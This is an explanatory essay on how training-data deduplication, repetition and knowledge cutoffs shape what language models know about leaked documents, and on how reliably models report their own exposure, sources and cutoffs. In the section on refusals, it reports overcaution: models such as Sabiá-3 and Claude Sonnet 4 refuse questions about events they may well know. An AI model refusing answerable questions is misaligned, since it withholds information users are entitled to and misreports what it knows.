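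Salesforce kept more of the information about frequency when it built its xGen-small models. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *xGen-small Technical Report* that developers should track natural frequency openly instead of letting deduplication determine it unnoticed. They record how often each document occurs, in how many crawls and on how many domains, and they keep several variants from each group of near-copies. The domain count would be a good starting point for estimating a leak's availability, but the trained model can't consult the developer's records. Those records affect the model only through any extra repetition the developer chose based on them.

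### Repetition by design

After deduplication, developers put some repetition back. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and used a small classifier to divide each topic into 20 levels of quality. They allowed the best pages to appear up to seven times. In one of their examples, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times each.

They also favoured some subjects and sources over others. Olmo 3's training text contains 4.5 times as many tokens from mathematical web pages as the collection it drew on, and about 0.7 times as many from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Regardless of how many people had read each, a clearly written leaked memo on battery chemistry might well appear several times, while a celebrity's leaked messages on a badly written gossip page might not appear at all.

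Other developers repeat each text according to how many duplicates it had, which preserves the order but shrinks the differences. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes one such scheme, in which a text with two to five duplicates appears three times and a text with more than a thousand appears ten times. A text with three thousand copies is therefore repeated only about three times as often as a text with three.

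The largest groups of duplicates are often standard text or spam, which is a good reason to limit their weight. *K2-V2* (2025), an open model that also repeats documents according to duplicate counts, found that groups of a thousand or more usually contain standard text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese web text, caps the weight of very large groups as likely spam. A duplicate count therefore does little to distinguish a leak with thousands of mirrors from standard text such as a cookie notice.

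Developers also add repetition that wasn't on the web. K2-V2's developers had another language model write questions and answers about selected pages, then added those questions and answers to the training text. The training text could therefore repeat the facts from one article about a leak several times.

### Five thousand mirrors against fifty articles

Consider two hypothetical leaked memos. Leak A appears word for word on 5,000 sites, but hardly anyone discusses it. No site still hosts Leak B, but fifty outlets have each written their own article about it. Suppose for now that the crawler collects every page and they all pass the basic filters.

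| What the developer does with copies | Texts from leak A | Texts from leak B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every copy | 5,000 | 50 |
| Keeps one copy of each text | 1 | 50 |
| Keeps one copy, then repeats A's memo seven times and drops 20 of B's articles as poor | 7 | 30 |
| Keeps one copy of each text per crawl, with every page online for ten crawls | 10 | 500 |
| Repeats each text according to its number of duplicates, up to ten times | 10 | 50 |

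Leak B leads leak A in every row except the first. Its fifty articles also state the same facts in many different ways, and models learned facts well from this kind of exposure in experiments by Wei and colleagues. A model would often learn little from one copy of A's memo, or even ten. A model trained this way would probably know about leak B but not leak A, although anyone can download A's memo and nobody can get B's.

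The result isn't guaranteed. If the fifty outlets blocked CCBot at the same rate as the publishers in the FT Strategies analysis, only about 16 of their articles would reach Common Crawl. More copies of Leak A might also remain than the table suggests. Real mirrors have different headers and footers, and Olmo 3's search for near-copies ran separately on 32 portions of the data, so up to 32 versions of the memo could get through that stage.

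Some developers also remove texts that say the same thing in different words. After MinHash, Li and colleagues compared documents by meaning and removed a further 19.4%. They gave a document two to eight points for each similar document, depending on how similar the two were, and removed it if it had more than ten points. They mainly wanted to remove template pages, such as tax calculators that differ only in the name of the state. But an article could also gain points quickly if 49 others covered the same event. They put the method's false positive rate at 28% even for the most similar pairs. If enough of leak B's articles scored as near-equivalents, B would lose much of its advantage.

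### Knowing what few people have read

The opposite error is to assume that a text must be public because the model knows it. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested this assumption with 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the technical publisher that co-author Tim O'Reilly founded. The publisher puts the first 1,500 characters of every chapter and all of chapters one and four online for free, and keeps the rest behind a paywall.

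The researchers showed OpenAI's models a passage of about 120 words alongside three paraphrases and asked which was the original. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even in books published after its training data ended, presumably because it can tell human prose from a machine's paraphrase, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a model trained on a book. The researchers therefore compared each model's scores on older books, which it might have trained on, with those on books too recent for it to have seen. They report the comparison as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. A model that had seen none of the books should get about 50%.

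| Model | Paywalled text (95% interval) | Free previews (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% (60–96) | 64% (36–93) |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56% (28–83) | 55% (20–84) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% (28–77) | 64% (39–86) |

GPT-4o apparently recognised paywalled text. Rosenblat and colleagues also stress that it did better on the paywalled text than on the previews, though one would expect the opposite if exposure followed public access. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the two intervals overlap heavily and the gap shrank to 64% against 60% when the researchers scored individual paragraphs instead of whole books. They also point out that the previews contain more formulaic introductions, which are harder to remember.

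GPT-4o Mini was meant as a check. Its training data ended at the same time as GPT-4o's, so if changes in language between older and newer books explained GPT-4o's result, Mini should have shown the same pattern. It didn't, but smaller models memorize less, so Mini could have scored near chance even if it was trained on the books.

The "non-public" text may still have been available online, because all the books were in LibGen, a large pirate library. The researchers suggest LibGen as a possible source but could not establish how the text reached OpenAI, and they allow that some excerpts may have come from users' own queries. If LibGen was the source, the paywalled chapters were themselves a leak, and anyone willing to use a pirate library could have read them. In that case, the study is evidence that a model can learn text its publisher never released for free, but not that it can learn text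 with no copies online.

Some material is openly online but has almost no readers. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audited a large collection of captioned web images and found personal information in it. *Position* (2025) cites the security company Truffle Security, which found about 12,000 working passwords and API keys (codes that give a program access to an online service) in Common Crawl's archive for December 2024. Olmo 3's web text runs to the end of that month, although extracting the readable text would probably remove keys hidden in a page's code.

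If a leaked password still works, its owner probably doesn't know it was exposed, since most people would change it if they did. Yet 63% of these secrets appeared on more than one page. A key pasted into a site's template could appear on hundreds of pages before anyone read it, so even the raw number of copies, before deduplication, can be a poor guide to how many people have seen a secret.

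## How does the knowledge cutoff distort the picture?

Filters and deduplication distort a model's picture of a leak, and the knowledge cutoff distorts it further because training text covers old events more fully than recent ones. Two leaks that spread equally widely can leave very different traces in a model's memory if one happened long before the developer stopped collecting text and the other only a few weeks before.

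A model's declared cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Its effective cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge is actually current, can differ from the declared one by months or years, and a model asked for its own cutoff often gives a third date.

### Why a cutoff is a slope

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. A leak brings news reports in its first week, and later follow-ups, court filings, blog posts and perhaps an encyclopedia article. If people write w(a) pages about a leak on the day it is a days old, the number of pages written by the cutoff is

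N = w(0) + w(1) + … + w(A)

where A is the leak's age at the cutoff. The sum has more than a thousand terms for a three-year-old leak and about sixty for a two-month-old one. The early terms are usually the largest, so the older leak won't have eighteen times as many pages, but it will tend to have more. Its pages have also had more chances to enter a crawl, and they may appear several times if the developer deduplicates each crawl separately.

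The imbalance is easy to see in OLMo 2, an open model whose training data ends in December 2023. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted how often the phrase "In [year]" appeared in that data for each year. The most frequent year was 2008 in the general web text and 2010 in a smaller, higher-quality collection used later in training. They also asked the models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Summer Olympics. Before any training to follow instructions, the models named the instance that was most recent at the cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older instance 81% of the time.

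Anthropic publishes two dates for some models, acknowledging that a model's knowledge is less complete for the last months of its training data. It says it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025.

### Which version of a page does a model know best?

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to measure it from outside the training data. Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of n tokens, then

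perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a model that predicted every token perfectly would have a perplexity of 1. Training on a text lowers the model's perplexity on that text, so the version of a page that a model predicts best is probably close to the version that appeared most often in its training data.

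The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version and averaged the results by month after dropping the most extreme 5%. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three older families of models, including Pythia and GPT-J, best predicted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the copy in their training text. RedPajama's training text included a copy from March 2023, yet the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023.

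They trace the mismatch to two causes. First, deduplication misses many near-copies. In one training collection, they found two documents that were identical except for spacing. The developers of another had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles came in from other sites. Second, new crawls contain a lot of old text. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 holds many versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016.

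When van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to five versions of the newer models OLMo 2 and Llama 3, it still gave dates three to five years before the declared cutoff. They got much closer with a test based on grammar, which finds the first year for which a model is more likely to continue "In [year] there" with "is" or "will" than with "was". Across 13 models, this test missed the cutoff year by about ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method.

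That makes the grammar test a better guide to when data collection ended. But a model trained on text about events in 2022 can still predict a page's 2019 wording better than its later wording, and for a leak the older date may matter more. For example, if an encyclopedia article once said that a leaked file was on a public server and now says that the server is gone, the training text may contain many copies of the old version and only one of the new.

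### Three dates for one model

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues looked for models' knowledge cutoffs by asking them questions about the news in *LLMLagBench* (2025). They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them into stories, and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions. They kept the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024, which left about seven questions a week.

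Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another model scored every answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500. An algorithm then searched the scores, in date order, for sudden drops. It chose the break dates that best divided the series into periods with different average scores, with a penalty for each extra break so that it wouldn't mark one at every bad week.

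| Model | Developer's date | Detected drops | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | October or November 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January or March 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | June 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

Grok-4 comes closest to the popular picture of a cutoff, in which knowledge stops abruptly. Its average score was about 1.7 until late 2024, after which its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 77%. The drop in score fits the cutoff date that Pęzik and colleagues report from its developer, xAI. Both dates in the last column for Grok-4 come from their paper, one from the text and one from a table.

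Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. In mid-2025, Anthropic said the model's knowledge was most reliable up to March 2025, but an October 2025 table from Anthropic lists January 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and March 2025 as the training data cutoff.

GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.72 on news from before September 2023 and 0.19 on later news. Pęzik and colleagues compare this with a declared cutoff of July 2024, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card lists June 2024, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page for developers lists 1 June. By OpenAI's date, the model's knowledge of the news dropped about nine months before the cutoff.

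Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier of two drops may mark the end of one phase of training. That is doubtful for February 2023, because at least 13 of their 35 models, from nine developers, have a drop in that month. Harder questions after that date, or web crawls that captured less of the news, would better explain the shared timing.

The models' own answers are the least reliable of the three kinds of date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a likely reason when they studied how a model learns to state the current year. The smaller version of OLMo 2 gave widely different years depending on how the question was worded. After its developers trained it on example conversations, it always gave 2023. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations, the model gave 2223. The stated year therefore comes largely from a small set of examples added late in training, and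 a stated cutoff probably has a similar origin. GPT-OSS-120B's answer of September 2021 is the cutoff OpenAI declared for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the model may have picked it up from text about earlier models.

Developers can put the correct date in the instructions a model receives at the start of a conversation. In the same experiments, this changed a suitably trained model's stated year 95% of the time, but hardly changed the year implied by its grammar. So a model can state today's date correctly while its knowledge still dates from an earlier year.

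### Where the slope lies in models of 2026

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured the slope directly, with 200 multiple-choice questions about financial news and markets for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's accuracy with a high level H, a low level L, and a straight line between them that starts in month S and ends in month B:

accuracy(t) = L + (H − L) × (B − t) / (B − S), for S ≤ t ≤ B

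Knowledge declines over seven or eight months in both models. The decline runs from October 2025 to June 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which was released in October 2026, and from November 2025 to June 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic declares a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Haiku 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and two other current models. Li and colleagues regard the Haiku date as a match with their own. However, their June date is the first month at the bottom of the slope, when most of the knowledge they could detect has already gone. OpenAI's date for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 February 2026, falls partway down. The two developers' declared dates may therefore mark quite different points on the slope, and neither date shows how far knowledge has thinned by then.

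The decline also varies by subject. Haiku 5.5's accuracy reached its lowest level in March 2026 for questions about market movements, in June for industry news, and in August for economic policy. Its training data ended before August, so some of the economic policy answers must have been guessable from earlier trends. These are all financial questions, and knowledge of leaks may decline at a different rate.

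### When a refusal looks like ignorance

Developers train chat models to decline questions about events after their cutoff, because the models would otherwise often invent an answer. A test that counts refusals as wrong can't distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that withholds it.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of questions in its first period and 46.8% in its second. If refusals scored zero, its average on the questions it answered was about 1.75 in both periods, so the drop in February 2023 came entirely from more frequent refusals. The model may have had less information about later events, or it may have had just as much and refused more readily. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

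Li and colleagues asked the same questions with and without an "I don't know" option. GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right on questions from January to September 2026 when it had to choose one of four answers. With the extra option, it declined to answer 96.4% of the time and answered only 3.5% of the questions correctly. Guessing explains part of the first score, but not most of it. If the model had learned a share k of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.538, which makes k about 38%. That is probably a little high, because the model might have ruled out some wrong options without having learned the right one. Even so, counting each refusal as an answer the model hadn't learned would miss most of the answers it had.

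Caution can also make a model refuse questions about events well before its cutoff. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall for notable world events, the model Sabiá-3 refused unusually often, even on events before its declared cutoff. So even if a model responds that it has no information about a leak, its training data may include a good deal about it.

### Four leaks against one cutoff

Suppose an assistant has a declared cutoff of June 2026, a slope like Haiku 5.5's, and no search tool. In December 2026, a user asks it about four leaked memos. About 30,000 people have read each memo, and each received similar press coverage in its first two months.

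The first memo leaked in June 2023. The training text includes three years of follow-up articles, so the assistant describes the leak easily. It would wrongly infer that this leak has spread further than the others, when people have just had longer to write about it. Comparing it with other leaks from mid-2023 would be fairer.

The second memo leaked in April 2026. On the line fitted to Haiku 5.5, three-quarters of the fall in accuracy has happened by April. The assistant recalls a forum thread or perhaps nothing, and would wrongly infer that only a small community saw the memo. Any text it did absorb about the leak also comes mostly from the first few weeks, when even a leak that later becomes famous may have few readers. An assistant that treats June as a sharp cutoff is especially likely to make this mistake, because it will expect to know about April events.

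Because the third memo leaked in September 2026, the assistant can't have read about it in training. It would have no memory of the leak whether ten people had read the memo or ten million, so having no memory of it shouldn't change the assistant's estimate. An assistant that overlooks this might conclude that the leak is obscure, or that the user invented it. To apply this rule, the assistant has to know that the leak came after its cutoff. A model that misdates its cutoff as badly as GPT-OSS-120B does could wrongly disregard what it remembers about several years of earlier leaks. Some models also make up answers about events after their cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32% of questions about events after its detected cutoff and attempted the rest, mostly without success.

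The fourth case, the Tarn memo, produces the most serious error. Suppose the memo leaked in March 2025 and a crawler collected pages in May, when the story was in the national press and the removals had not begun. By July, most copies had disappeared. The assistant would have learned about the coverage, and perhaps the names of the sites that carried the memo, and would wrongly infer that anyone can still find a copy in seconds.

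A June 2026 cutoff may not prevent this, even though the copies had disappeared almost a year earlier. Developers combine many crawls, including old ones, and a missing page adds no text to the later crawls that could offset the earlier ones. The model can learn about the removal only if someone wrote about it, and those reports may be outweighed by what people wrote while the memo was easy to get. If the removal had come after the cutoff, the training data would contain no reports of it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model as encoding facts as they stood at its effective cutoff.

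Even a model that has learned of a change may not mention it. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map. When the question gave no date, 12 of them gave only the old answer for 89% to 100% of the places that the reform had merged into others. Many of these models had learned of the reform, and they gave the new answer when the question named it. An assistant asked whether the Tarn memo is online might similarly answer yes, but mention the removals if the user asks whether anyone took it down.

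The assistant may still be right about how widely the memo spread, but its impression of whether the memo is available and easy to find is out of date, and nothing in its memory indicates this. Comparing an older model with a newer one wouldn't reliably reveal the memo's removal either. Cheng and colleagues note that Common Crawl deleted *New York Times* articles from its recent collections over copyright concerns. A newer model may therefore not know an article that is still on the newspaper's site.

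## How well can a model judge spread when simply asked?

A user could skip these indirect signals and ask the assistant how widely known the Tarn memo is. Without a search, any answer is a self-report, meaning a statement by the model about its own knowledge, its sources or how well known something is. The model can answer only from its weights, so everything that distorts its training data also distorts the answer. Still, a self-report might be a useful summary, since it could draw on bits of knowledge that a quiz about the memo would miss.

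No published study appears to have asked models how widely leaks have spread and checked their answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compares models' and people's ratings of how private a text is, but an extremely private text can still be widely published. The best available evidence is about the fame of people, places and products.

### Asking about 2,000 names

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two Olmo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, how popular various things were. They also counted how often each thing's name appeared in the models' public training text, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens.

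The researchers drew 5,000 entities at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, for each of five types: people, locations, organisations, art and products. They used GPT-4.1 to discard ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, then counted mentions of each entity under its name and remaining aliases. From each type they kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, 2,000 in total. They measured public interest by adding up the views of each entity's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training data ended.

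The researchers asked the models about popularity in two ways. In the direct version, the model gave each entity a popularity score from 0 to 1,000, and they averaged three attempts. In the pairwise version, the model chose which of two entities was more popular and briefly justified its choice. They asked about each pair three times and took the majority answer.

Pairwise choices don't automatically produce a ranking, because a model may put A above B, B above C and C above A. The researchers therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity i a strength sᵢ such that

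P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Fitting it finds the strengths that best account for all the choices, and these strengths give the ranking. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with exposure, averaged over the five types.

| Rank correlation with exposure (ρ) | All entities | Rarest 200 of each type | Most frequent 200 of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, direct score | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
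| 7B model, pairwise | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, direct score | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairwise | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |

In the first column, asking the larger model gives about as good a guide to exposure as Wikipedia page views do. The values in the other two columns are much lower, and the way the researchers chose the entities explains most of the difference.

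### Why the overall figures are so high

Sampling only the two extremes makes the task easier. Imagine a judge who can always tell a very famous name from a very obscure one but is otherwise guessing, so that the order within each group of 200 is random. The rank correlation would still be about 0.75. More generally, for a judge who never confuses the two groups,

ρ(all) = 0.75 + 0.25 × [ρ(rarest) + ρ(most frequent)] / 2

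The 32B model's direct scores reached 0.753, hardly more than the judge who guesses the order within each group. The model's scores partly reflected the order within the groups, so they must also have placed some frequent names below rare ones. If the scores had separated the two groups perfectly, the results within each group would have produced 0.825. Mozafari and colleagues left out the 4,600 entities of each type between the extremes, and including them would probably have lowered the overall correlation.

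Most leaks resemble the rare group. A few, such as the Pentagon Papers, are widely known, but the typical leaked memo has few or no articles about it. Among the rare entities, the larger model's direct scores had a correlation of 0.243 with exposure, and its pairwise choices had a correlation of 0.308. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a correlation of 0.308 corresponds to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

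Some of this weakness is unavoidable, since the rarest names may differ so little in exposure that no judge could order them well. An assistant faces the same difficulty with leaks, though, because it may need to distinguish a memo read by one forum from one read by a whole profession, and both may be rare in the training text. The results also varied a lot by type. The 32B model's pairwise correlation was 0.481 for rare products but only 0.137 for rare people, and it isn't obvious which of these a leak would resemble.

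Exposure also may not reflect public interest. Among the rare entities, the correlation between exposure and Wikipedia views was just 0.101. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that page views become unreliable for obscure entities, but the figures fit another explanation equally well. Page views may still record what people look up, while the number of mentions in training text no longer tracks it. Either way, a model that perfectly estimated its exposure to an obscure leak would learn little about how many people were interested in it.

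They also conclude that models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia views. But their table compares everything with exposure, and they report no correlation between models' judgements and page views. That correlation would matter most for estimating a leak's reach, because page views are the study's closest measure to a count of readers.

Other studies have measured related correlations and found very different values. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) used the probability that a model assigns to a name as a measure of the name's familiarity. Across 22 models, this probability had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with Wikipedia views, ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), page views had a correlation of 0.351 with how often names appeared in 200,000 Wikipedia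 articles. The studies used different entities and measures, so the gap may not mean much, but it is a good reason not to assume that 0.755 holds in general.

Mozafari and colleagues leave events and claims to future work, and a leak involves both. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that whether a model knows a fact depends on how many training documents state it, not on how prominent its subject is. But when a model is asked how well known a fact is, its estimate may still depend on the subject's prominence. It might rate an obscure memo leaked from Apple as well known because Apple is, though nobody seems to have tested this.

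### Are comparisons better than scores?

Pairwise choices agreed with exposure better than direct scores did in every average in the table. The advantage was largest for the 32B model on the most frequent entities (0.509 against 0.358), but for rare people the same model did worse with pairs (0.137) than with scores (0.204).

A plausible explanation is that choosing between two names requires no scale. A score of 300 means little unless the model uses the scale consistently, whereas "more popular than" means the same thing in every question. However, the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The pairwise prompt also required a justification, which may have helped by itself. The model also compared each entity with 399 others, three times each, so the entity's final position rested on roughly 1,200 judgements, while its direct score rested on three. Averaging so many judgements removes a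 lot of random error, but an assistant in the middle of a conversation would make only a few comparisons.

Comparisons have a practical advantage for leaks. If somebody has counted the readers of a few reference leaks, we can ask the assistant whether the Tarn memo is better known than each of them, and use its answers to estimate roughly how many people have read the memo. A score of 300 out of 1,000 alone can't be converted into a number of readers.

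Psychologists do something similar when they use models to rate how familiar words are. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) gives an example prompt that lists familiarity ratings of 2 for "imam", 4 for "theology" and 7 for "fridge", then requests a rating for a new word. The guide warns that a prompt may work well for one task or model but badly for another, and it recommends checking the estimates against human ratings. Psychologists have large collections of such ratings for words, but nothing comparable seems to exist for leaks, so there would be little to check the assistant's placements against.

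### Counting diary entries

Fame may be too vague to ask about. It would be more concrete to ask the model how many separate documents about the leak its training data included. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* by training models on the diaries of invented people.

Each diarist had one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document with a heading such as "Tom's Diary Entry 3" and a few random details. The researchers asked the models to recall all of a person's entries in order. An answer was correct only if it contained every entry, without errors, and nothing else. The researchers also trained the models on worked examples of this task for 90% of the diarists, and tested them on diarists whose examples had been held back.

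Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, stopping too soon or inventing extra ones. Larger models recalled the right number when they had enough diarists to learn from. The size needed varied between model families. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million parameters answered 92% of the questions perfectly, while the smallest Pythia and Flan-T5 models answered 22% and 13% perfectly. The task was much easier for models when the researchers merged each person's entries into a single document, so a large part of the difficulty was in combining what they had learned from separate documents.

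The result is good evidence that a model's weights can store how much separate material the model saw about a topic, and that training can teach the model to retrieve that information. It is much weaker evidence that a model can count its sources, because the researchers never asked the models for a number. The entries had numbers in their headings, so a model could recite them in order until it reached one that nothing followed. When the researchers started an answer with the second entry, the models continued with the third and fourth, which fits that explanation.

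The entries also had different contents, whereas documents about a leak mostly repeat one another. Fifty articles about the Tarn memo would share the same few facts, and 5,000 mirrors would share every word. A model could recall all the facts without remembering how many documents stated them. Prato and colleagues add that heavy training on the diaries made their models overfit to the task, and that the findings may not extend to topics from ordinary training or to many more than eight documents.

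### Can a model say where its knowledge came from?

An assistant might not need a count if it could identify the kind of source it had learned from. The event is probably well known if the assistant learned about the memo from national newspapers, but may not be if it learned about the memo from one hobby forum.

Ordinary training gives a model little basis for judging how widely a leak has spread. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which tests how well models judge the reliability of sources, describes their stored knowledge as "not cleanly attributed". Researchers have trained models on documents labelled with their web addresses, but so far only as small proofs of concept. A developer can instead trace sources from outside the model with a tool like the one described in *OLMoTrace* (2025), which finds training documents that contain the same wording as a model's answer. But the tool needs a searchable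 copy of the entire training text. An assistant asked about its sources has no such copy, and its answer may be as unreliable as the cutoff dates that models give for themselves.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Investigating How Pre-training Data Leakage Affects Models' Reproduction and Detection Capabilities*, asked open models the simpler yes-or-no question of whether a given text was in their training data. They use "leakage" to mean that a text got into the training data, whether or not anyone had leaked it in the ordinary sense. The models couldn't classify the texts correctly without examples, but with 16 labelled examples in the prompt, the models did about 7 percentage points better on average than existing detection methods.

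That improvement may have little to do with memory. Most of the texts labelled as absent were paraphrases or altered versions by GPT-4, so the examples may have taught the models to spot machine rewriting, as GPT-4o apparently could in the test on O'Reilly's books. Even a correct "yes" would show only that the memo was in the training text, not how often it appeared there or on what kind of site.

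Models may do better at the narrower task of saying whether an answer came from a document in the conversation or from their own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters do this. For example, a model might read "The capital of France is Tokyo" in a document, answer "Tokyo", and correctly report that it used the document.

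As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them later. After a model had read a document and answered a question, the researchers replaced the stored results for the document with those for an irrelevant one, then asked the model for its source. The source it named never changed, although it could quote the new document. Next, they left the document's results unchanged and replaced those for the question and answer with results from another run. In that run, the model had given the same answer after reading a different document. The model then named the source from the other run every time.

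So these reports depend on traces left by the process of answering and aren't just guesses made afterwards by rereading the document, which is a point in their favour. But Afendulev and colleagues say they haven't established how accurate the reports are in general, and they kept only runs in which the model first gave the report they expected. When the document correctly named Paris as the capital, the expected report was "document", even though the model already knew the answer. The trace might record that a relevant document was available, rather than that the model relied on it. If a user pastes in the Tarn memo and the assistant says it learned the contents from the conversation, the memo could still have been in its training text.

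The stored results also last only as long as the conversation. The weights keep what the model learned in training, but there is no evidence that they keep a similar record of where it learned each thing.

Models can misidentify the source of information even within one conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models on word pairs. In some pairs the user supplied both words, and in others the model made up the second. When asked straight away, the models always recognised the words they had made up. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. Their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. Newer and larger models may well do better, but tracing a fact back to a web page seen in training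 is harder than this task.

### The dispute over introspection

Some researchers argue that models can report on their own internal states, which would make a model's report of its own exposure to a leak more credible. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added patterns representing particular concepts to the internal activity of Claude models and found that the models could sometimes detect the change.

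Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think such conclusions are premature. They ran a similar test on four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no internal interference. The models often reported interference in this condition too, even when told to distinguish it from the prompt's influence, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, which may be better at this than the open ones.

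Their other objection matters more for leaks. In an earlier study, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity, which seemed to require access to that activity. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input text did at least as well, so the models could have worked out the labels from the text too.

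An assistant could judge a leak's fame from its description alone. "A memo about battery fires at a small bicycle maker" sounds obscure, even to someone who has never heard of it. A guess made this way might be right, but it would contain no information about the model's training data. To test whether a model does more than guess from the description, researchers could give the same description to a similar model whose training ended before the leak. If both models gave the same estimate, it probably came from the description.

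Singh and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can introspect. They cite work in which a specially trained model predicted its own behaviour better than another model that had the same information, though they argue that even this falls short of introspection in the strict sense. The distinction hardly matters for leaks, because an assistant whose estimates were reliably more accurate than an outsider's would be useful however it produced them.

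A model can misjudge even whether it knows a fact. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they could answer factual questions, then tested them. They scored the judgements by AUROC, here the chance that a model was more confident about a question it got right than about one it got wrong. When they taught the models new facts, accuracy rose in all seven, but AUROC fell in six. In the worst case, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training the models directly on the judgement afterwards repaired it and kept most of the new knowledge. A developer could presumably do the same for judgements about leaks, but would need to know the right answers.

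### From "I know this" to "people know this"

Even if the assistant correctly judges that it has learned the memo, it still has to estimate how many people know it, and its own knowledge is a poor guide to that number.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to predict how hard exam questions would be for students. They compared the predictions with real students' results on four sets of questions: American medical licensing exams, Cambridge English reading tests, and the verbal and maths sections of the SAT, a US college admission test. The average rank correlation was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical exams to 0.41 for SAT maths. The medical exams depend most on specialised knowledge, so they are probably the closest to a leak that circulates among experts.

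More capable models weren't reliably better at judging difficulty. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Advanced models tended to overestimate the students, probably because a model that can answer nearly every question can't use its own errors to predict which ones students will find hard. In the medical results, more than 90% of the models could answer 70% of the questions in the third that students found hardest. Telling the models to answer as a weak student barely helped, since it usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

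The models also agreed more with one another than with the student data. If several assistants gave the same answer about the Tarn memo, their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, because they learn from much of the same web text and can share the same mistake. Averaging one model's predictions over several imagined levels of student raised GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced noise rather than to success at imagining students.

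The paper also reports that the models were nearly blind to their own limits, because their predictions of difficulty for students barely matched their own errors (average AUROC 0.56). But a model that predicts students' difficulties well might still fail this test, because it makes different mistakes from students.

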